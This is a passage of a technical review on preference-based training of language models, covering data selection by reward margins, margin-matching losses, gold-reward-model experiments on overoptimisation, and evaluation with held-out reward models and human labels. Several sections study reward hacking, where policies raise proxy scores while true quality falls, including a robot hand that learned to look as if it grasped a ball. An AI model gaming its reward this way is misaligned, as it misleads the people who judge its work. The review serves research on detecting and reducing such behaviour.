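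Pairs with near-zero implicit margins did slightly worse than random pairs on all three datasets, and much worse than pairs with the largest implicit margins on two of them. This counts against the other half of alignment potential, the use of small implicit margins. But alignment potential is meant to select pairs that also have a large explicit margin, and Deng and colleagues did not test that combination. Their implicit margins also measure something different. They come from a small model trained on 2,000 random pairs, so a large positive margin means that this model learned the preference from other pairs. In SimPO's version, a large positive margin means that the chosen response is more predictable than the rejected one.

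An earlier version of the paper compared adding the margins with multiplying them, much as BeeS does. Adding lets one large margin make up for a small one. On the summaries, it gave a win rate of 63.8%, compared with 83.3% for multiplying. On the other two datasets, the methods were within 2 points of each other.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, combining the margins was only slightly better than using the better one alone. Deng and colleagues trained two Llama-3-8B models on 6,000 pairs from each of two datasets. In these four settings, BeeS had a length-controlled win rate 0.2 to 1.3 points above the better single margin and 2.7 to 3.8 points above the worse one. The implicit margin did better on the original UltraFeedback pairs, and the explicit margin did better on pairs whose responses came from a Llama model. The main benefit of combining them may be that developers don't need to know in advance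 which one to use.

Deng and colleagues base BeeS on a theory of label noise. They argue that, in a model whose reward is a weighted sum of features, random labelling errors shrink the fitted weights towards zero, and selecting pairs with large margins enlarges them again. The two effects may not cancel. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor would also leave every ranking unchanged, as in the earlier example of randomly reversed labels.

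The value of β in training affects how many pairs are needed. With β = 0.01 instead of 0.1, a pair with a log-ratio difference of 30 has an implicit margin of 0.3 instead of 3, so it still has a strong influence on training. At this setting, training on 3,000 pairs selected by BeeS worked about as well as training on the full dataset of nearly 60,000. But such a small β allows the policy to move far from the reference model, and Deng and colleagues show damaged outputs, including an answer about dicing vegetables that is full of stray symbols and code.

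### Evidence from other selection studies

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the alignment-potential results. The closest evidence comes from Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, who assume a gold reward model in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* and select pairs by the difference between the scores it gives the two responses. Training on pairs with larger differences produced better reward models and policies, especially for smaller base models, and the advantage persisted when the researchers added noise to the reward estimates. The 20% of pairs with the largest differences often matched or beat the full dataset. These results support the explicit margin in alignment potential but don't test the implicit one.

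*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) ranks pairs by influence, an estimate of how training on one example changes a model's performance on others. Pairs with medium influence gave a better training signal than those with small or large influence, and which pairs were valuable depended on the model. Both findings are consistent with using the policy's own state to select data while avoiding extreme cases. They also suggest that any rule that always prefers the largest or smallest scores may select too many unusual pairs.

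A comparison with random selection is informative only if the difference exceeds the variation between training runs. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of active selection in online DPO, where the policy generates new pairs during training, reports means and variances over several random seeds. Huang and colleagues report no such variation, which matters most for their near-ties on Gemma. They also kept 40% of the data in their main selection test, while Deng and colleagues kept 10% and Qi and colleagues found 10–15% best for their own rule. A fair test would apply each rule to the same pairs, keep the same share and repeat the training with several seeds.

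### Using the margin as a training target

A developer can also train the policy to close the gap between the two margins, instead of using the gap to select pairs. In *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) take a rating of each response and convert the difference in quality, q, into a target probability σ(γq), where γ sets the scale. In their example of two short poems, ratings of 10 and 1 give a target of 95%, while ratings of 10 and 7 give about 70%. Ordinary DPO uses a target of 100% for both.

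The loss for a pair with implicit margin m is

−σ(γq) log σ(m) − (1 − σ(γq)) log σ(−m),

which is lowest when m equals γq. The size of the push on the margin is proportional to σ(γq) − σ(m). If γq is 2, the push is 0.38 at an implicit margin of 0 and disappears at 2. At a margin of 5 it is −0.11, so training pulls the margin back towards the target. This removes the reason for dropping the outer absolute value from the ideal gap, because training can now close the gap from either side.

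Kim and colleagues tested the method on two datasets, taking the difference in quality between responses from GPT-4's ratings for UltraFeedback and from Reddit users' votes for SHP. GPT-4 then scored the trained models' answers from 1 to 10 on MT-bench, a set of two-turn conversations. On SHP, ordinary DPO lowered the score of a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model from 6.84 to 6.49, while margin matching raised it to 7.23. On UltraFeedback the scores were closer, at 7.40 for DPO and 7.53 for margin matching, and for a 2-billion-parameter model they were practically equal. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback with margin matching also judged responses more accurately, scoring 75.6% on RewardBench against 73.0% for DPO, although its accuracy on the safety questions fell by 2.6 points.

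The larger gain on SHP makes sense if many of its pairs are nearly tied. A target near 50% prevents the policy from learning a strong preference from a difference of a few votes. Setting targets this way does not protect against a large mistake in the ratings. If a reward model supplied a scaled margin of 6.2 for the *Zulu Dawn* pair, the target would be 99.8%, and the push towards the wrong answer would be almost as strong as in ordinary DPO. Ru and colleagues instead add a term to the loss that rewards larger margins, which increases the influence of the labels, whether right or wrong.

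## Comparing alignment methods when a reward model plays the human

Ideally, a comparison of DPO, margin matching and reinforcement learning would end with people judging the trained models. Researchers often replace these people with a gold reward model, whose scores they treat as the true preferences. The gold model scores both responses in each pair, and the higher-scoring one is labelled as chosen. The researchers then train a policy directly on these labels, or use them to train a proxy reward model and optimise a policy against it. Finally, the gold model scores the trained policy's responses.

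The advantage is that r* is known for every response, including those the policy writes only after training. If training raises the proxy's score by 2 points and the gold score by 0.5 on the same scale, three quarters of the apparent improvement is error.

### Gold reward rises and then falls

Overoptimisation, the problem that led to this design, occurs when a proxy's score keeps rising while the quality it stands for stalls or falls. It first appeared in experiments that used human judgements. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers trained several policies against one reward model with different KL penalties, and labellers compared the policies' summaries with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with stronger optimisation, labellers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated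 with labellers' preferences.

Measuring the whole overoptimization curve takes many labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human labellers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. This model labelled 100,000 pairs without noise, always choosing the response it scored higher. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the other 10,000 for validation.

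They optimised against each proxy with best-of-n selection and with PPO, and measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows from n alone:

KL = log n − (n − 1) / n,

which is 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. The gold reward, counted from zero at the start, followed two formulas:

best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)

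reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the gold reward rises, and β sets how strongly overoptimisation pulls it down. Each formula has its own α and β, and neither β is the penalty constant in DPO. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α / 2β = 2.5, where the gold reward is 1.25, and returns to zero at d = 5. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) = 4.5, where the gold reward is 1.8, and returns to zero at d = 12.2.

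Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the formulas by trying different shapes, so a good fit alone would be weak evidence. But they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the gold reward well when they tested it up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, while α for reinforcement learning hardly changed. In the example, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from d = 4.5 to d = 10.3 and raises its height from 1.8 to 3.1. A larger policy gained less from the optimisation but reached its peak at almost the same distance. A KL penalty did not raise the gold reward at any given distance, so it had the same effect as stopping early. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

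The choice of horizontal axis also affects comparisons between methods. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n for the same gain, so it looks inefficient when plotted against KL divergence. When plotted against the proxy's score, the two methods look similar, and reinforcement learning reaches a higher peak.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. Random error does not explain it. If the proxy's score were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, the gold reward would rise by half a point, on average, for every point gained on the proxy. But a proxy may learn that longer answers are better because this was true throughout its training data, and then reward answers far longer than any in that data. An accuracy test on ordinary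 responses would miss this error, which may be why Wen and colleagues concluded that accuracy alone may not fully reflect overoptimisation.

### How much optimisation a dataset supports

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that more comparisons helped, but they found no clean formula for the effect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, from September 2026, proposes one. In its theoretical model, the gold rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation SD, and the average gain over the starting policy is at most

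SD × √( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) ),

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the probability that a given response suits a given prompt.

The bound reflects the fact that the highest of m draws from a normal distribution lies roughly √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean. A policy with a KL budget of K can do about as well as picking the best of e^K responses. But M comparisons contain at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the data give no information about any others. If 2pM is 100, the second term is 4.6, and a KL budget above 4.6 cannot raise the bound. Ten times as much data raises that limit by only about 2.3.

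To test the dependence on M, the study used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The number of comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, the researchers ran best-of-N selection on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward. For the smallest proxy, a line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M.

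A line in log M explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. Under log M, every tenfold increase in data brings the same gain. Under √(log M), going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons brings about 11% less gain than going from 3,000 to 30,000. The data for the smallest proxy cannot distinguish the two formulas, but with noiseless labels √(log M) fits the two larger proxies significantly better.

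The study also drew labels at random from the Bradley–Terry formula, using the gold scores as r*. Of these labels, 33.6% differed from the noiseless ones. The peaks still grew slowly with M, although the fits were looser, at 94.7% to 96.3%.

The experiment is a limited guide for developers for two reasons. Every prompt had 300 comparisons, so a larger M always meant more prompts, and the result may not hold for additional comparisons on the same prompts. The researchers also used the gold reward to find the best N, but a developer without a gold model would not know where to stop. They did not train any policies by reinforcement learning, and they name policy training and human preferences as the next things to test.

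### Testing remedies

Researchers also use gold models to test ways of reducing overoptimisation. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the earlier design with open models and, in some experiments, reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and came from AlpacaFarm, a project that simulates human feedback. They trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

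Suppose the five proxies score one response 3, 3, 3, 3 and 8, and all score another response 3.5. The first response has the higher average, 4 to 3.5, although only one proxy scores it above 3. The second has the higher minimum score, 3.5 to 3. It also ranks higher, 3.5 to 2, if half the variance is subtracted from the average.

With best-of-n selection, the two cautious rules showed no overoptimisation, while averaging did when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent overoptimisation. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance.

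Another remedy is to collect new labels on the policy's latest responses and retrain the proxy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton derived a prediction for this from their formula. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the gold reward is

k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d (α − β log d + β log k).

The last term is the benefit of retraining. It grows by 0.69βd with the second round, 0.41βd with the third and 0.29βd with the fourth.

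Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds. They used the same gold model as Coste and colleagues, proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters, and new labels for 1,000 instructions per round. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed, and for most versions the gains levelled off after about three rounds. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even when the proxy was trained only on data from the latest round. Training the proxy on labels from all rounds worked better.

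The diminishing gains resemble the prediction but are not a test of it, because the prediction assumes that each round continues from the previous round's policy. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by returning to the original policy every round. When they continued from the latest policy, it overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover in the next two.

### Ranking training methods

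In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared training methods using a gold model. They chose Nemotron-4-340B-RM, a reward model with 340 billion parameters, and treated its scores as ground truth. The model scored several responses from the starting model for each of 120,000 prompts, and each training pair consisted of the highest-scoring response and a random one.

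Their own method, RPO, trains the implicit margin towards a multiple of the explicit margin. Apart from a constant, the version in the table below uses the same loss as Kim and colleagues' margin matching, but with reward-model scores in place of ratings. The comparison also includes KTO, a method based on prospect theory, and RLOO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each response's reward with the average reward of other responses to the same prompt.

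For Llama 3 models of two sizes, the table gives the percentage of test prompts on which the gold model scored the trained model's response higher than the starting model's.

| Method | Feedback during training | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Gold labels on fixed pairs | 70.5 | 81.7 |
| SimPO | Gold labels on fixed pairs | 71.6 | 79.6 |
| KTO | Gold labels on fixed pairs | 65.8 | 68.9 |
| RPO | Gold margins on fixed pairs | 69.1 | 78.7 |
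| RPO | Gold scores on new responses | 78.6 | 85.7 |
| RLOO | Gold scores on new responses | 77.9 | 78.5 |
| RPO | Proxy scores on new responses | 57.3 | 52.9 |
| RLOO | Proxy scores on new responses | 57.3 | 52.6 |

Whether training on new responses beats training on fixed pairs depends on what scores the new responses. At 8B parameters, both online methods outperform DPO when the gold model scores the responses. When they use a proxy trained on the gold model's preferences instead, they do much worse than DPO, and the proxy's score keeps rising while the gold score drops. Developers who rely on human labels need a proxy for online training, because people cannot score every new response during training. Sun and colleagues recommend online training when a strong reward model or a verifier is available, and repeated rounds of training on fixed pairs when the labels come from people.

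They did not try to find the best way to train the proxy, however, so a better one might close the gap.

On fixed pairs, RPO had the gold model's exact margins, which measure how much better the chosen response was, while DPO had only the labels. The two still performed within the margin of error of each other at 8B, so the margins did not noticeably help, even though they were correct by definition. They might help more on close pairs, which should be less common when the chosen response is the best of several.

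### What a gold model takes for granted

A gold model makes experiments easy to repeat and interpret. In a preliminary test by Sun and colleagues, the gold reward rose steadily during training, while scores on MT-bench fluctuated too much to show which of two training sets was better. But the policy was trained to satisfy the same gold model that later scored it, so the steady rise may not reflect what people want.

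The design also assumes that preferences fit on a single scale. A gold reward model's labels never contain the cycles or divided opinions described earlier, so the comparison cannot measure the advantage of a method built to handle them.

The labels are also more regular than human labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton added no noise. Coste and colleagues reversed a random 25% of labels, which affects obvious choices as often as near-ties. Sampling labels with the Bradley–Terry formula concentrates errors on close pairs, but how often they occur depends on the scale of the gold model's scores. Doubling every score would make errors rarer without changing which answer the gold model prefers. None of these methods introduces errors that consistently favor one kind of answer, whereas human annotators may share a preference for longer or more confident answers.

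The last assumption is that a proxy differs from the gold model as it would differ from people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that reward models are substantially correlated with each other. If the proxy and the gold model both reward confident mistakes, training raises both scores, which would look like progress and make overoptimisation seem milder than it is. The experiment could also overstate overoptimisation, since a proxy with a few million parameters may imitate a large gold model less well than a good modern reward model imitates people.

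Even a gold model that agreed perfectly with human labels could fail to capture what labellers want, because they sometimes choose what only appears to match their intentions. Gao, Schulman and Hilton mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. Their experiments cannot detect such failures, because the gold model's scores are correct by definition.

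### Whether the rankings carry over to people

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) directly tested whether a simulation ranks methods as people do. The researchers trained and judged models once with simulated preferences and once with preferences from 16 crowdworkers. They used 13 prompted judge models as simulated annotators, rather than a gold reward model, and reversed 25% of the training labels at random. The table gives win rates against Davinci003, an OpenAI model.

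| Method | Simulated | Human |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| DPO | 46.8% | not tested |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration (training on best-of-n responses) | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Supervised training, 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Supervised training, 10,000 examples | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Further training on the chosen responses | 36.6% | 37.9% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.94. The paper's main correlation is 0.98, but it includes models that Dubois and colleagues did not train, such as GPT-4 and the original LLaMA, which differ so much in quality that almost any judge would rank them correctly. The simulation reversed the two supervised models but put the four preference-based methods in the same order as people did. A random ordering of four methods would match one time in 24.

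This agreement is encouraging evidence that the simulation can rank methods that differ widely, since the four methods span 17 points in the human column. It is less relevant to methods that score close together. PPO and DPO tied exactly in the simulation, but people never judged DPO, so the experiment doesn't show which they would prefer. Simulated annotators and crowdworkers also both preferred longer responses, and the best methods produced longer ones, so part of the agreement may come from this shared preference.

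The experiment also shows that agreement on individual pairs can be misleading. The pool of simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%). A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people at least as often and was much more consistent. Yet when the simulation used only that prompt, overoptimisation disappeared and best-of-1024 did much better than PPO, contrary to the human results. Dubois and colleagues attribute part of the overoptimisation with human labels to the annotators' variability, which makes the proxy less accurate.

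Gao, Schulman and Hilton found overoptimisation even with perfectly consistent labels, so label noise is not its only cause. But consistent labels can change which method performs better if they delay the peak in performance more for one method than for another.

A simulation can also rank training methods the way human feedback does, even when the models trained on its preferences do poorly with human judges. The PPO model trained on the varied simulated preferences won only 43% of human comparisons, against 44% for its starting point and 55% for PPO trained on human preferences. Training on preferences from the single GPT-4 prompt produced a better model to release, at 50%, although that simulation was worse for choosing a method.

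AlpacaFarm covered simple, single-turn instructions and models based on LLaMA 7B, so its result may not apply to current systems. Later human evaluations addressed narrower questions. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), participants preferred product descriptions from a model trained on simulated feedback to those from the untrained model in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). This confirms the improvement on one task but does not rank methods. The Chatbot Arena experiment by Frick and colleagues does not rank them either, because it varied the reward model and kept the training method fixed.

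Other researchers use a language model as the judge instead of a gold model or people. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compares methods in what it calls a realistic setting by having GPT-4o judge successive versions of each model.

Cost is a serious obstacle to comparing methods that perform similarly. If people preferred one method's answers to another's 51% of the time, it would take about 10,000 judgments for that lead to reach two standard errors. At Lambert's price of a dollar or more per label, the comparison would cost at least $10,000.

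## Testing proxy-based results with separate evaluators and human labels

An evaluation is circular when it uses the same proxy that labeled or selected the training data. Suppose a reward model scores long answers too highly. It selects long answers as the chosen responses, training makes the policy's answers longer, and the reward model then gives the policy a higher score. The score would also rise if the reward model accurately predicted human preferences, so the increase doesn't show whether it does.

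*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a reward model's scores can be misleading. Its experiment used ARGS, which steers a language model as it writes by scoring the likely next tokens with a reward model, multiplying each score by a chosen strength and adding the result to the token's log-probability. Qwen3-8B answered 1,000 prompts at several strengths, and GPT-4 compared 300 of the answers with those of the unsteered model. As the strength increased, the average reward rose, but the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 rated the steered answer at least as good fell below 40%. Capping the reward for each token lowered the reward model's scores but improved GPT-4's ratings, so a researcher with only the reward model's scores would have preferred the uncapped version.

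Circularity can be harder to notice when a study uses several reward models. Li and colleagues developed a ranking method that combines benchmark results with reward-model scores. They fitted one version to scores from LM Arena's reward model and another to scores from the public Skywork model, but measured the accuracy of both against LM Arena's model. On coding prompts, the version fitted to LM Arena's model reached 78% accuracy and the other reached 59%. The first version had an advantage because it was evaluated against the same model whose scores it was fitted to.

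Neither figure measures accuracy on human choices. LM Arena's model matched 74% of human votes on coding prompts. If the 74% and 78% rates applied to the same pairs, the first version could agree with people on 52% to 96% of them, or on 63% if the two kinds of error were independent.

### Why selected pairs look better than they are

Selecting data with a proxy inflates its scores even before any training. Suppose the two responses in each pair are in random order, so that the true margins average zero. The proxy measures each margin with an error that also averages zero. If margins and errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected true margin of a pair measured at m is

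m × V_true / (V_true + V_error),

where V_true is the variance of the true margins and V_error that of the errors. When the variances are equal, a pair measured at +2 has an expected true margin of +1. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A measured margin can be large because the true margin is large or because the error happened to be positive, and usually both contribute. If both variances are 1, about 8% of the pairs measured at +2 have a true margin below zero.

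With the same variances, the 10% of pairs with the largest measured margins have an average measured margin of 2.5 and an average true margin of 1.2. Rescoring them with the same reward model still gives 2.5, because its errors have not changed. A second reward model with unrelated errors would give an average of about 1.2, even if it were no more accurate than the first, because its errors did not affect which pairs were selected.

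When researchers try ten training settings and report the proxy's score for the best one, that score is also inflated. Testing the best setting on new prompts removes the part of the inflation that came from a lucky choice of prompts, but it doesn't remove a consistent bias, such as scoring longer responses higher, because the proxy has the same bias on the new prompts.

### Scoring with a second reward model

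Wang and colleagues also used one reward model to guide a language model and another to score the result. Their method changes the reward that guides the writing, because a faithful reward can be too weak to overcome the habits of the original model. In their example, a model gives a left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, while the user values the answers at 1 and 2. With β = 1, optimising these rewards under the KL penalty raises the neutral answer's share only to 23%. Exaggerating the rewards to 0 and 3 raises it to 69%. In practice, the method replaces each reward r with

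B × σ( α(r − m) ),

where B is the maximum, α sets how steeply the reward rises, and m is a threshold calculated for each prompt.

In the main experiments, the original reward model both supplied r and scored the answers. With ARGS, shaped rewards scored higher than ordinary ones in all four settings, for example 3.33 versus 3.23 in one of them. The next table gives the results with separate evaluators.

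| Guiding reward model | Evaluating reward model | Ordinary reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 3.20 | 3.40 |
| UltraRM-13B | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | −0.97 | −0.66 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | UltraRM-13B | −4.58 | −4.52 |

The shaped reward did better in all three tests, so its advantage is not specific to the reward model that guided the writing. But the comparison leaves out the unsteered model, so it does not show whether steering improved the answers' scores from the second reward model.

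Wang and colleagues then measured how often the reward models disagree by having three of them rank ten responses to each of 300 prompts, which gives 45 pairs per prompt. UltraRM disagreed with the Qwen-based Skywork model on 40.3% of pairs and chose the same best response for 19.7% of prompts. It disagreed with the Llama-based Skywork model on 31.0% of pairs and chose the same best response for 35.7% of prompts. Two models choosing at random would agree on the best response for 10% of prompts. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger disagreement explains the small gain of 0.06 in the last row of the table. This is plausible, but the last two rows also differ in the steering method, and their scores are in different units.

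When two reward models disagree on a pair, one of them is wrong, so a disagreement rate of 40.3% means that at least one model has an error rate of at least 20%. Agreement is harder to interpret because shared mistakes raise it, as in the earlier check of dataset labels. UltraRM's higher agreement with the Llama-based model therefore doesn't make that model the better check on UltraRM.

GPT-4 also compared the method's answers with those from other ways of setting the reward. It rated the method's answers better than or equal to those from ordinary rewards in about 67% of comparisons. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the improvement is not due to reward hacking, meaning a higher score without better answers. But the 67% combines wins and ties. The method lost about 33% of comparisons, so it won more often than it lost only if fewer than about a third were ties. Ties are likely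 to be common, because GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 10.

### Held-out evaluators in image generation

Studies of image generation often use several reward models in one experiment, which makes it easier to see what biases they share. In *Follow-Your-Preference*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied inpainting, which means filling in a missing part of an image. An inpainting model produced 16 candidates for each prompt, and a reward model picked the best and worst as the chosen and rejected images for DPO. Shen and colleagues repeated this with nine reward models, then scored each trained model with all nine and with GPT-4. The table shows some results for BrushNet, an inpainting model, on the EditBench benchmark. Each evaluator has its own scale.

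| Evaluator | Before training | Pairs chosen by HPSv2 | Pairs chosen by PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 23.076 | 23.742 | 22.933 |
| HPSv3 | 0.403 | 1.061 | 0.469 |
| ImageReward | −1.296 | 0.128 | −1.364 |
| PickScore | 20.616 | 20.725 | 20.732 |
| GPT-4 | 57.046 | 57.658 | 59.550 |

Three of the four reward models scored the HPSv2 version higher, and the fourth, PickScore, scored its own version only slightly higher. GPT-4, however, rated the PickScore version clearly higher. With more training data, the reward models' scores for the HPSv2 version rose, but GPT-4's scores fell considerably in the later stages. Shen and colleagues suspect that HPSv2 shares biases with many of the other reward models.

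The images suggest that one of these biases may be in visual style. HPSv2 tends to favour bright lighting, rich detail and vivid colours, while PickScore favours dimmer, simpler and more muted images. BrushNet already produced vivid images, and training on HPSv2's choices made them excessively bright and detailed. A second inpainting model, FLUX.1 Fill, produced plainer images, and the version trained on HPSv2's choices got the highest GPT-4 scores. Because the same bias can help one model and harm another, a reward model that works well as an evaluator for one policy may not work well for another.

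This interpretation depends on GPT-4 being a good judge, which Shen and colleagues describe as an untested assumption. They also had 30 volunteers compare images without knowing which model had produced them. The volunteers preferred FLUX.1 Fill trained on the reward models' combined rankings to the original version in 45% of comparisons, with 40% ties. This is good evidence that the combined rankings improved the images, but it does not settle the disagreement over BrushNet, because the volunteers did not compare the HPSv2 and PickScore versions. The combined version's high reward-model scores are also partly circular, since its training pairs were chosen using the same models.

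Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) kept the training target and the other evaluators further apart in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*. They trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5-M on preference pairs meant to make it write legible text in images. They measured legibility by automatic text recognition (OCR) and added three evaluators that had no role in the training: GenEval, which checks whether the image contains what the prompt asks for, and the reward models HPSv3 and UniReward. The table compares the original generator with versions trained with three methods: FlowDPO, which adapts DPO to this kind of generator; training on the chosen images alone; and ThermoDPO, the paper's own method, which adds a term that anchors training to the chosen images.

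| Method | OCR | GenEval | HPSv3 | UniReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.59 | 0.63 | 8.68 | 3.03 |
| FlowDPO | 0.70 | 0.46 | 6.83 | 2.89 |
| Chosen images only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 9.59 | 3.19 |
| ThermoDPO | 0.87 | 0.65 | 9.46 | 3.16 |

FlowDPO raised the OCR score by 19% but lowered GenEval by 27% and HPSv3 by 21%, so it would have looked successful if judged on OCR alone.

The ranking of the other two methods depends on whether the average includes OCR, the training target. Han and colleagues average the relative gains on all four measures, which puts ThermoDPO ahead of training on the chosen images alone, 16.0% to 13.1%. Without OCR, the average gains are about 5.5% for ThermoDPO and 9.0% for the other method, which scored higher on all three held-out evaluators. ThermoDPO is still a reasonable choice for someone who mainly wants legible text, but the held-out evaluators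 don't show that it produces the best images overall.

The results also depend on the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the image. The table uses a scale of 4.5. At 2.0, FlowDPO raised HPSv3 from 5.38 to 7.18, but GenEval still fell, from 0.53 to 0.49. Han and colleagues also had people compare images for 30 prompts, and the participants generally preferred ThermoDPO's images for visual quality. If each prompt gives one independent judgment, a preference share near 50% has a standard error of 9 percentage points, so only large differences would be clear.

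### When a second evaluator adds little

The earlier example of a pair measured at +2 shows how shared errors weaken a check. Suppose a second reward model has the same error variance as the first, which again equals the variance of the true margins, and its errors have a correlation of c with the first one's. For a pair that the first measures at m, the second will on average give

m × (1 + c) / 2.

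With c = 0, the average is +1, which is the expected true margin. With c = 0.5 it is +1.5, and with c = 1 it is +2. In that last case, the second reward model appears to confirm the first one's result, although half of the measured margin is error.

Averaging more reward models of the same kind reduces error only up to a point. If each model's error has a variance of 1 and any two errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the error variance to 0.6, and adding more cannot reduce it below 0.5.

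Two reward models may make the same errors if they were trained on the same preference data or started from the same language model. A judge model can also share errors with a reward model through a less direct link. For example, GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback, so a reward model trained on those ratings learns to imitate GPT-4's ratings. If that reward model selects the training pairs and GPT-4 judges the trained policy, the judge is also the original source of the reward model's training labels. A judge from another company avoids this link, but it may still share the reward model's preference for long or confident answers.

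Li and colleagues report results that could reflect this kind of overlap. On maths prompts, they ranked 18 language models once by benchmark answers alone and once by scores from the public Skywork reward model. The benchmark ranking had a correlation of 0.57 with the ranking from LM Arena's reward model, and the Skywork ranking had one of 0.62. With the public leaderboard, which reflects human votes, the correlations were 0.68 for the benchmark ranking and 0.54 for the Skywork ranking. These differences are small for a sample of 18 language models and may be due to chance. Still, an evaluation that used only LM Arena's reward model would have rated the Skywork ranking above the benchmark ranking, which matched human votes more closely.

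A second evaluator is more useful when its known biases are opposite to those of the first. If training on HPSv2's choices substantially raised PickScore's scores, HPSv2's bias towards vivid colours would be an unlikely explanation, because PickScore favours muted ones. For text, a researcher could similarly check a reward model that favours long answers with one that favours short ones. Pairs on which reward models disagree, such as those Luo and colleagues collected, can help identify these opposite biases, but deciding which model is right still requires human judgments.

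### Correcting a proxy with a small human sample

A small set of human labels can correct the average of a proxy without any assumption about how the proxy makes its errors. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-powered inference*, introduced a general method for this. The researcher scores a large dataset with the proxy, collects human labels for a small random sample, and uses the sample to measure the proxy's average error. For an average, the estimate is

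human average on the sample + (proxy average on the large set − proxy average on the sample).

Suppose a reward model favours the chosen response in 72% of 10,000 pairs. The reward model also scores 400 other pairs drawn at random from the same dataset, and one person judges each of these pairs without seeing the label.

| | Reward model favours chosen | Reward model favours rejected |
|---|---|---|
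| Person favours chosen | 268 | 72 |
| Person favours rejected | 28 | 32 |

People favour the chosen response in 340 of the 400 pairs, or 85%, and the reward model does in 296, or 74%. They differ on 100 pairs, or 25%. The corrected estimate is

85% + (72% − 74%) = 83%.

The reward model alone would have given 72%, which is probably more than ten points too low, even though the standard error would have been only 0.4 points.

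The correction removes the bias, but it adds noise. The difference between the human and proxy verdicts on a pair is 1, 0 or −1, with a mean of 0.11 and a variance of 0.25 − 0.11² = 0.238. The standard error of the corrected estimate is therefore

√( 0.238 / 400 + 0.72 × 0.28 / 10,000 ) = 0.025,

or 2.5 points. The human labels alone give 85% with a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 400), or 1.8 points. Adding 10,000 proxy scores has made the estimate less precise.

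This can happen whenever the proxy is inaccurate, and Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve the problem by giving the proxy a weight λ:

human average on the sample + λ × (proxy average on the large set − proxy average on the sample).

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the proxy. The two proxy averages have the same expected value, so the estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance. For an average, the most precise choice is

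λ = covariance of the human and proxy verdicts / ( variance of the proxy's verdicts × (1 + n/N) ),

where n is the number of human-labelled pairs and N the number of others. In the example, both favour the chosen response in 67% of the sample, so the covariance is 0.67 − 0.85 × 0.74 = 0.041. The variance of the proxy's verdicts is 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.192, which gives a λ of about 0.2. The estimate becomes 84.6%, and its standard error falls to about 1.7 points.

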